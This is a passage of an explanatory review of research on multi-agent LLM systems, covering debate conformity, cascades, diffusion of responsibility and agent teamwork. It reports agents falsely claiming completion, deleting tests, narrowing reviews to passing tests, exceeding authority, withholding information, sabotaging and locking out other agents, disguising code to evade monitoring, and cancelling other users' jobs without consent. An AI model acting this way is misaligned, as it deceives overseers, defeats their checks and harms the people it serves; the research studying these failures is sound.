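*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types, including missing or incomplete verification, incorrect verification and information withholding. The first two would cover an orchestrator that accepts "all tests passed" without checking, or that checks and draws the wrong conclusion. Information withholding applies whether a subagent forgot to pass on a warning or hid it.

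*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a real system in which a team of agents translates programs from C to Rust and reports to a manager. Every role uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. A worker ends each attempt with a status such as "DONE", "BLOCKED" or "INFEASIBLE". Wang and colleagues assumed that any of these could be false, so they designed the system to have other agents test and review the work before the manager accepts it.

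In one translation, the worker had to remove all "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's protections against memory errors. It reported that this was infeasible, but a person overruled it and suggested another approach. The worker then repeatedly reported that the work was done, although the reviewers kept pointing out that unsafe code remained. The worker had been told exactly what was wrong, so missing information can't explain its false reports. Wang and colleagues don't report how often workers made false claims, so the case shows only that feedback doesn't always stop such claims.

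The agents that check the work can fail too. In another translation, the testing agent removed 21 tests it was supposed to update. Even a correct report of success had limits, because all six finished translations passed every test the agents had been given but only 62% to 92% of the tests that Wang and colleagues had kept hidden.

The most serious case involved the manager. Wang and colleagues tested how Reboot performed when it had to translate each program all at once instead of feature by feature. With the largest program, the worker first tried to pass off the original C program as its translation. After the system caught this, the manager began to guide a real translation, but judged the task too complex and declared it a failure.

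Wang and colleagues removed the manager's option to declare failure and tried again. The manager then told the testing and reviewing agents to check only the tests that already passed. This complied with the system's rule that testing and review must come before approval, but avoided any real check. As a safeguard, a fresh manager repeated the whole process, and it did the same thing. The resulting translation passed only 50 of the 83 tests.

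Even with accurate reports from the testers and reviewers, the team's approval would have been misleading, because the manager had chosen what they looked at. An overseer would have had to read the manager's instructions to notice the problem. This was a single program, and the second attempt might have gone differently for other reasons, but the result fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that models report failure more honestly when they have an accepted way to do so.

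## Debate experiments: when agents side with the apparent winner

The report writer in the earlier example switched to blaming the coder after seeing that two teammates had done so. Multi-agent debate lets researchers study such switches closely, because the questions usually have known answers and every agent answers once before it hears from the others.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the best-known version of debate in 2023. Each agent first answers a question alone and explains its reasoning. A program then pastes the other agents' answers and explanations into each agent's context and prompts it to answer again, using them as "additional advice". After several more rounds (five in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* by Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), the team adopts the most common answer. In another version, a judge model reads the exchange and picks an answer.

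Du and colleagues found that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites a later study in which majority voting explained most of the gain, and debate alone did not make answers more likely to be right.

### The value of independent votes

Suppose that five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

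10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The vote is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If the other four agents copy the first, all five are right or wrong together, so the team is right only 70% of the time. Yet the copied vote is always 5–0, which looks more convincing than the 3–2 and 4–1 votes that independent agents often produce.

Real teams can score far below 83.7% even before any agent defers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a vote among all five was right 76.2% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting among copies of one model adds little because they tend to make the same mistakes.

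Copying can also be sensible for each agent but bad for the team. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) sets out the formal argument. Agents take turns choosing between A and B, and each sees the earlier choices and a private clue that is right, say, 70% of the time. If the first two agents choose A and the third has a clue for B, the third can infer that there are two clues for A and only its own for B. A is still more likely to be right, so it should choose A. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A whatever its clue was, so it learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision as the third.

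From then on everyone chooses A, regardless of their own clue. A lead of two is enough to start this *cascade*. With clues of this quality, about 15.5% of cascades settle on the wrong answer, however many agents join later. If a hundred agents each voted on their own clue instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

### Arguments, head counts and deference

An agent that changes its answer may have read a better argument, or it may have treated the number of agents on each side as evidence. If neither justifies the change, it has deferred to the other agents. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a design that lets us calculate how much evidence a head count provides. In one task, an agent sees a symptom that points to one of two diseases with a probability of two thirds. It then sees diagnoses from one to three clinicians, each of whom is right two thirds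 of the time.

If one clinician's diagnosis conflicts with the symptom, the evidence is evenly balanced. If two clinicians give the conflicting diagnosis, it has a two-thirds chance of being right, and with three the chance is 80%. An agent that follows three clinicians is therefore weighing the evidence correctly, but one that consistently follows a lone clinician is giving that opinion too much weight.

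Most debate questions don't come with such clues, so researchers remove or fake one part of the debate at a time. They show answers without reasons, attach empty reasons to wrong answers, script a majority to give the same wrong answer, or change the names on the answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also compares debates with and without stated confidence, since showing confidence might speed up agreement but spread overconfidence.

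Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested the effect of attributing claims to people. They showed agents the same claims as plain text, as text repeated six times, or as the views of six named people, then asked the agents to answer again. Attributing the claims to people lowered the average rating of the new answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with repeated text. Repetition alone made almost no difference. Giving one of the six people a title such as "team leader" lowered ratings by another 0.03 to 0.04 points. These effects are small. The attributed version also changed the phrasing and the apparent number of speakers, so the names alone may not explain them.

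### How often agents switch, and in which direction

The five GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. The researchers asked each agent those questions again in three separate ways: with no new information, with the other agents' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning. In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing anyone else's.

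In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. When it saw the other answers without any reasons, it switched to one of them in 960 of those cases (29.3%). The switch corrected an error in 349 cases, introduced one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

These totals understate how useful the switching could be, because about half of the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it had no correct teammate to follow. After adjusting for how many teammates shared the agent's original answer, the researchers found that agents moved to a correct answer in 33.1% of cases where one was available. Agents that started with a correct answer abandoned it for a wrong one in 24.4% of cases.

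Reading teammates' arguments helped agents no more than seeing only their answers. In another 487 cases, the agent switched its answer only after reading its teammates' reasoning. The switch corrected an error in 146 of these cases and introduced one in 166.

The researchers also tested whether an argument needs any substance to persuade. They gave each model one teammate's wrong answer in 500 cases. These cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

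| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to adopt a wrong answer supported by general text that only resembled reasoning than one simply stated to be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to do so, and the text made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when given a plausible argument about the actual question. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, the percentages don't measure how often models adopt wrong answers in ordinary debates.

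### Majorities that exist only in the prompt

A model may also defer to others when it only reads that they agree. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked models to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a cluttered log. The prompt always included a wrong code as a preliminary guess. In some versions, the researchers also invented a team of named AI auditors and told the model that the team would check its answer. If there were two or more auditors, the prompt included a claim that they had already agreed on the wrong code.

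In the software bug report version, GPT-5.4 was right every time without auditors and 97% of the time with one auditor who had expressed no opinion. When two auditors were said to agree on the wrong code, its accuracy fell to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 100% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100%. The wrong code was in the prompt throughout, so the claimed agreement caused the drops.

Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but conformity seems a better description, because adding a single auditor without an opinion usually made little difference. It changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting, though in the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the number of auditors grew. In the software setting, GPT-5.4's accuracy was higher with five auditors (37%) than with two.

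GPT-5.4 often cited several of the relevant facts in its written reasoning but still gave the wrong code. Shehata and Li interpret this to mean that the model found the right answer but reported another to please the group. That may be true of some runs, but their measure counts the facts a model cites, and a model can cite facts without drawing the right conclusion from them.

A scripted majority had a much weaker effect in Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). They showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven supposed participants, on tasks ranging from comparing lines to logic puzzles. The models abandoned their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials. Asking them to reason step by step cut the rate to 6.7%.

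Soffer and colleagues then told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue". The models followed a wrong majority from Group Blue in 16.4% of trials and one from Group Green in 4.2%. A group's colour is unrelated to its accuracy, so neither the arguments nor the head count can explain this gap. When the models reasoned step by step, the gap was smaller, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%.

Groups based on a shared model family gave less consistent results. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models resisted a majority from another family more than they resisted an unlabelled majority. In Shehata and Li's software setting, GPT-5.4 did worse with five GPT auditors (29%) than with five Claude auditors (47%), but in another setting it did better with the GPT auditors (62% against 43%).

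### Running tallies and early leaders

Testing whether agents back a winner requires letting them see who is winning. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a team of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set. On each turn, an agent could either propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new proposal restarted the voting.

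The answer that received the first vote won in 54.1% of tasks when agents couldn't see the votes and in 67.8% when they could. Some agents gave the tally as a reason for their vote, with one writing that an answer "has already received the majority of votes". However, the visible tally also included earlier voters' reasons, so those arguments may account for part of the increase. A good answer is also likely to attract both the first vote and later ones, which is why the first-voted answer often won even when votes were hidden.

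In a separate test, Tian and colleagues showed the agents which model had written each answer. GPT-5's answers won 40.9% of tasks, up from 29.8%. This could be deference to a well-known name, but GPT-5 also voted for itself more often, in 88.4% of its votes, up from 81.0%. The share of tied votes rose from 14.1% to 23.2%, and in every tie at least one agent had voted for its own answer. Self-voting is the closest these debates come to credit seeking, though an agent that thinks its answer is the best would do the same.

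Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied tallies without arguments. Their agents chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and recommended the ones they liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers created separate populations of 720 agents, in which each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Another population saw no counts, so its recommendations measured each song's appeal on its own.

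Songs that took an early lead tended to keep it. When the list put the most popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. This was true of all 13 models, and of 12 when the list was in random order. In the experiment with people that Hashemi and colleagues adapted, popularity moved closer to a song's independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. It did not do so consistently in the model populations.

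The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music while the models read lyrics. Song recommendations also have no right answer, and an agent could reasonably think popular songs are safer to recommend. Still, the experiment shows that a count can sway later choices without any persuasion. Neither experiment rewarded agents for backing the winner, so the results don't show that agents wanted a share of the credit.

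More capable models were generally less influenced by the counts, and on average the five reasoning models strayed less from their independent choices than the other eight models. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for teams that make decisions in sequence. Large models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. High agreement doesn't prove copying, though, because strong models may reach the same decision independently.

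A team can have an early leader even without a tally. *When Order Matters* (2026) kept the models and questions fixed and changed only who spoke first. The first speaker had a disproportionate influence on the majority's answer. When a strong agent spoke after weaker ones instead of before them, it had much less influence and the team was less accurate.

### Whether debate beats a simple vote

Yao and colleagues call a debater sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer to agree with others who are wrong, and a judge sycophantic if it repeats a polished or confident answer without noticing its errors. They found a correlation of 0.90 between how often debaters gave up correct answers and how sycophantic another model, GPT-5-mini, rated them. A high correlation is partly expected, because GPT-5-mini was checking for agents that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures partly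 count the same events.

Their main measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*, covers debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. It is the share of these debates that didn't end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. In two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the rate was between 80% and 86%. But the measure counts a debate as collapsed even if the agents continued to disagree, or if two out of three ended up with the right answer, so it exaggerates how often debate led teams to a wrong answer.

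Yao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that sycophancy makes debates less accurate than single agents. On MMLU-Pro, every three-agent debate beat its best member working alone by 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, three-agent debates were within 0.6 points of the best single agent, and two-agent debates did worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also found that debate reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA, and could do so on other tests even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

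Comparing a debating team with one agent doesn't show whether the discussion helped, because the team also votes. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the vote was right on 76.2% of questions before any discussion and 77.35% after agents read each other's reasoning. It was also right on 77.35% when agents reconsidered alone instead. Reading each other's reasoning used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

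In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made a similar comparison with teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents answered, then revised their answers twice. Before revising, they saw their teammates' reasoning in one version, reasoning about unrelated questions in another, and only their own earlier answer in the third. The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and a set of difficult questions from MMLU.

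| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat revising alone, although it used more than twice as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and all but the first row are based on only 100 questions.

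Deference doesn't explain all of these losses. On GSM-Hard, Ministral abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading its teammates' reasoning, but it adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and the team agreed less than when its members revised alone. Unrelated reasoning also lowered Ministral's accuracy sharply, so distraction probably caused much of the problem. Qwen's losses on MMLU-Hard look more like conformity. It adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and debate raised agreement within the team from 82% to 90% while lowering accuracy.

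Debate is more likely to help when the models are stronger and more varied. Tian and colleagues' team of four models scored 87.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.9% for its best member, though a difference this small could be chance. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had calculated the distance to a quasar as 6 billion parsecs. One teammate had also chosen 6 but another had chosen 9, and this disagreement prompted it to recheck its calculation instead of choosing a side. It then got the correct answer of 8.

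Some agents are also too stubborn to benefit from debate. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compared models' tendency to conform with their tendency to stick to their own answers. The tendency to conform was usually stronger, but the reverse was true for Mistral-7B on a set of school mathematics problems. A remedy that makes every agent less willing to change its answer would make such a model worse.

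### Judges who read the discussion

A judge might help, since it has no earlier answer to defend and no vote to follow. In Yao and colleagues' two-agent debates, adding a judge raised accuracy by between 1.6 and 6.5 points. The gains were smaller with three agents. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable had little effect on accuracy.

But a judge that reads the discussion may rate the same answer differently because of what others said. Guerra and colleagues had six models rate answers from 1 to 5, once without and once with the six named people's answers, but not their ratings. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

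The reverse pattern could be a contrast effect, in which an answer looks better next to bad ones, although the experiment didn't test this. It does show that not all judges side with the group. Because judges can shift in opposite directions, a developer who averages their ratings may see little change even if each judge has shifted. The judges were also imperfect without any outside opinions. They rated known correct answers 3.9 on average and known wrong ones 2.3, compared with 4.9 and 1.6 when they had the answer key.

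### Remedies within debate

Hiding the votes until everyone has voted is the simplest remedy for siding with a leader, and Tian and colleagues' results support it. The same remedy applies when agents vote on who caused a failure. In *POIROT* (2026), unanimous votes rose from 0–39% of cases to 30–79% when agents read one another's self-assessments first. An overseer can also save each agent's first private answer, which the debate procedure already produces. Those answers show whether a 5–0 vote reflects five independent judgements or four agents who started with different answers and then joined the fifth.

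Hiding names prevents agents from deferring to each other based on group labels or reputations. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, there were fewer ties and agents voted for themselves less often when answers were anonymous. However, names can be useful if one agent is more reliable on a topic, and hiding them doesn't reduce the influence of a majority.

Mixing models doesn't always help, though it should make the agents' errors less alike. Yao and colleagues found that a team of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.1% for three Qwen agents and 65.2% for three Llama agents. On CommonsenseQA, a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored 81.0%, while both same-model pairs scored almost 84%.

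Developers can also assign an agent to disagree. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", and tried every combination. Teams of peacemakers generally did worst. The researchers recommend mixing the two types, although their Qwen–Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. Even then, the pair scored only about one point higher than it did without such instructions, and picking the best of 81 combinations somewhat exaggerates the gain. *When Order Matters* reports that when the strong agent spoke last, accuracy improved most if only that agent was told to be less agreeable.

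The evidence is mixed on whether one correct dissenter keeps agents from following a wrong majority. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites a study in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced conformity. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter to the other one, the model followed the wrong majority more often, in 21.4% of trials instead of 16.7%. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that agents were right 5.6% of the time when all four teammates were wrong, 14.0% when one was right and 61.2% when two were.

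Another option is to tell every agent to ignore the majority. The prompt in *Free-MAD* (2025) forbids agents from using majority opinion as a reason and tells them to keep their own answer if they can't tell whether the others are right. It also requires them to find specific errors in the other agents' reasoning, which at least directs their attention to the arguments.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested a prompt that encouraged independence. The study first used the answer key to find agents that had started with the right answer, and gave the prompt to those most at risk of abandoning it. Accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points. Without the answer key, the study could predict which agents were likely to switch but not which of them would be wrong to do so. The prompt then prevented corrections as well as errors, and accuracy didn't measurably improve.

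## Experiments on teams that divide the work

When a team divides a task, each agent works on one part, and a fault that shows up only in the finished product may fall outside every agent's part. In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, so any one of them could get it right alone. Anthropic had found that teams of agents reach more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does, and Srinivasan and colleagues set out to explain this difference. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team.

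### One agent against nine

The manager agent and eight coder agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. In the task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

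The safety score is the share of cases that the program catches. No program can catch 95% of the cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. A program that stays within $1,000 can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the teams with a single agent that used the same model and built the whole program. They tested five Anthropic models and ran each set-up about 30 times per model. Mythos Preview's teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than its single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

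Dividing the work seemed to do more harm with more capable models in the first task, but not in a second task, where agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. These goals conflicted too. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects, and another model rated how ethical the proposals were. Teams did clearly worse than single agents with Opus 4.1 and somewhat worse with Opus 4.7, but the gaps were smaller with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on a different task.

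The goals conflict, since a program that treats fewer patients saves money but misses more cases. A low safety score therefore largely reflects which goal the team favoured, and doesn't show that anyone was careless. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent knows the whole task. They examined the transcripts to find out whether the teams had neglected the patients.

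### What the agents did about the harm

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each agent's transcript and answered five yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the agent had tested the complete program on real data and looked at the results. Reading a teammate's report didn't count. The second was whether it had seen actual harm, such as a long list of missed sepsis cases. Just working out that the goals conflicted didn't count.

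If the agent had seen harm, the model also recorded whether the agent tried to fix the problem, deflected it to a teammate or rationalised it as needing no fix. An agent that did none of these was classed as ignoring the harm. The model had to quote evidence from the transcript for every yes answer. Asking a teammate to correct the code counted as an attempted fix, so an agent could both attempt a fix and deflect.

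Mythos Preview's sepsis teams tested the complete program less often than its single agents did. They also discovered harm less often and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. The teams did worse even though a team was credited with a behaviour if any of its nine agents showed it.

Averaged over the five models, an agent discovered harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender, where no ordinary Mythos Preview team discovered any. Some programs may have had little harm to find, but these rates suggest that agents passing a known fault to each other was not the usual problem, because in most runs no agent had seen a fault.

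Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 18.4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, to 16.8 when they added discovery, and to 3.9 when they added attempted fixes. Together, they account for 84% of the gap, and adding attempted fixes removed more than half of it. On the recommender, the three behaviours account for 16%, which could be due to chance.

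The table shows how many points each set-up gained over the ordinary team, before and after this adjustment.

| Set-up | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: gain after adjustment | Recommender: gain | Recommender: gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
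| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The 84% is only an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the set-ups but couldn't assign testing, discovery or fixing. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. Its instructions warned against reasoning backwards from the outcome, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for attempted fixes in runs that had gone well. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is therefore fairly strong on the sepsis task and weak on the recommender, and it comes only from Claude models.

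### Making one agent responsible for the whole

The safety lead in the table was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file, whoever wrote it. The safety document specified what a safe system must do, and the manager gave it to every coder along with their part of the work.

Only the lead and document together reliably brought teams up to the level of single agents, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender. The lead alone raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 79 points but didn't change Opus 4.1's. The document seems to work differently from the lead. Agents given the document didn't test more or discover more harm, and its benefit hardly shrank after the adjustment, so it probably made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

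Reviews didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Adding a group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but didn't improve Sonnet 4.6's score and slightly lowered Opus 4.6's.

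In another version, all eight coders were told that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw in anyone's code. This gave every coder roughly the same permission as the lead but did not close the gap, so a lack of permission can't be the only reason ordinary teams left the problem alone. It seems to matter that one agent alone has the job of checking the whole system.

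A lead also helped when agents worked for different people. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 simulated researchers each had an agent and shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Without a lead, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight researchers did better than the single agent.

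However, the lead may have helped mainly by setting priorities. In a related test, four agents competed to get their users' repairs into a software release before a deadline. With a lead and a priority order from the release manager, the team achieved 97% of the best possible value, up from about 80%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order did about as well without a lead.

A title alone can also have very little effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In one version, the prompt made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. The safety lead's duty was much narrower than the CEO's, and it could check the result by running the program.

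### Keeping to an assigned task or shirking

An agent that sees a fault and does nothing may be shirking, or avoiding work it knows is its own. It may also be keeping to its assigned task and leaving the fault to whoever it thinks is in charge. The transcripts can look identical in both cases. A developer can help the second kind of agent by giving it a clearer or wider task, but a shirking agent would need monitoring or a different reward.

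The results with the safety lead mostly support the idea that agents keep to their assigned tasks. When checking the whole system was one coder's job, the coder generally did it. If coders had been skipping the check to avoid work, they would have had as much reason to skip it after it was assigned as before.

One of the tests by Paliskara and colleagues also provides some evidence for this. Each agent tried to get one urgent patient seen at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine appointment and finding a new time for the patient who lost it. Agents running Sonnet 5 often avoided this rescheduling by suggesting a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. When callers gave all the facts at once, the agents did this for 53% of the patients they failed to book in time. The share was 78% when the facts arrived over several calls.

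This apparent shirking largely disappeared with clearer instructions. The researchers told the agents not to pass urgent patients off, to act on information from other callers, such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Successful bookings rose from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 and from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, better than a single agent handling all the calls without these instructions. The agents were evidently able to do the work, and willing once the instructions made it their duty.

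The shared-budget test may not show shirking, although agents in larger teams were less likely to act. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. This resembles what Darley and Latané found among witnesses to an emergency. But an agent that did nothing also left its own user's jobs undone, so it wasn't benefiting from the others' work. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, and some agents may have held back because the budget was short.

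The best evidence against the idea that agents only keep to their tasks comes from an experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). Ten copies of a model were given different pieces of information. Each agent needed four pieces to complete a task and could ask the others for them. Agents earned revenue only from their own completed tasks, and sending information neither cost nor earned them anything. They were instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

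Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To separate ability from willingness, the researchers automated either the requests for information or the answers. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request, so it could ask for information and use it. It reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them.

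These agents were clearly told to cooperate and had a teammate asking for help, so keeping to an assigned task can't easily explain their silence. Sharing would not have reduced their revenue either. In teams that performed poorly, the agents' private reasoning often described withholding as deliberate, though Yadav and colleagues note that such reasoning may only rationalise a choice. Paying agents a small bonus for sharing improved cooperation. Hiding how many tasks the other agents had completed made some models less competitive but deprived other models of useful information.

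The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In ordinary runs it answered 94.6% of requests and its teams reached 50% of the maximum, but they reached only 17% when the program made the requests. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have received more requests than they could handle, and part of what the experiment classifies as unwillingness may be overload. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

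Agents also fail to pass on information that nobody has asked them for. Anthropic gave groups of four agents some shared facts that pointed to a wrong choice, and gave each agent private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people make the same mistake, because discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. So if an agent leaves an important fact out of a report, that is not good evidence that it was hiding the fact.

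Agents don't always keep to their task, either. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a workday, with other models playing their coworkers. In one task, the agent runs a television channel's schedule and has to tell an advertiser that its show has been displaced. In two of three runs, Astra 6.2, the best agent in the test, offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

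Across 11 models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with other people, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. The last figure includes matters such as keeping confidences, so it doesn't measure how often agents own up to errors, credit colleagues or expose a colleague's mistakes. The average agent did no better on discretion than professionals who did the same workdays, but it beat them on everything else.

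Letting the models reason more reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. The coders in divided teams did too little beyond their part, while these office agents often did too much. One possible reason is that the coders' limits were in the task they had just received, while the scheduler had to find its limits in a contract among its files.

### Sabotage, disguise and claims about other people

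Agents can behave much worse when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages and didn't tell them about each other. The agents quickly and wrongly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, when each was only following its own instructions. Over four hours, they locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs.

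Some agents also disguised their code as another agent's. An Opus 4.6 agent working in Rust planned to make its program identify itself as "typescript" so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. The purpose was to survive, not to get a teammate into trouble, but anyone who used the program's label to trace a fault would have blamed the wrong agent.

Many agents stopped once they understood that the conflict came from their instructions. They removed their malicious code, apologized in writing and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program). These apologies show that agents can accept blame without being accused, at least when the conflict is over. The agents reached a truce in 98% of Mythos 5's runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

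Mythos 5's agents sometimes settled the matter with a speed contest between the languages. In one case, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its reasoning that it should avoid appearing to shop for a metric. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. Choosing a measure this way is a subtler form of credit seeking than a false report, because every number can be accurate.

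Agents that represent different people can also gain at each other's expense. In the shared-budget test, Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so an overseer who looked only at the group's score would reward the interference.

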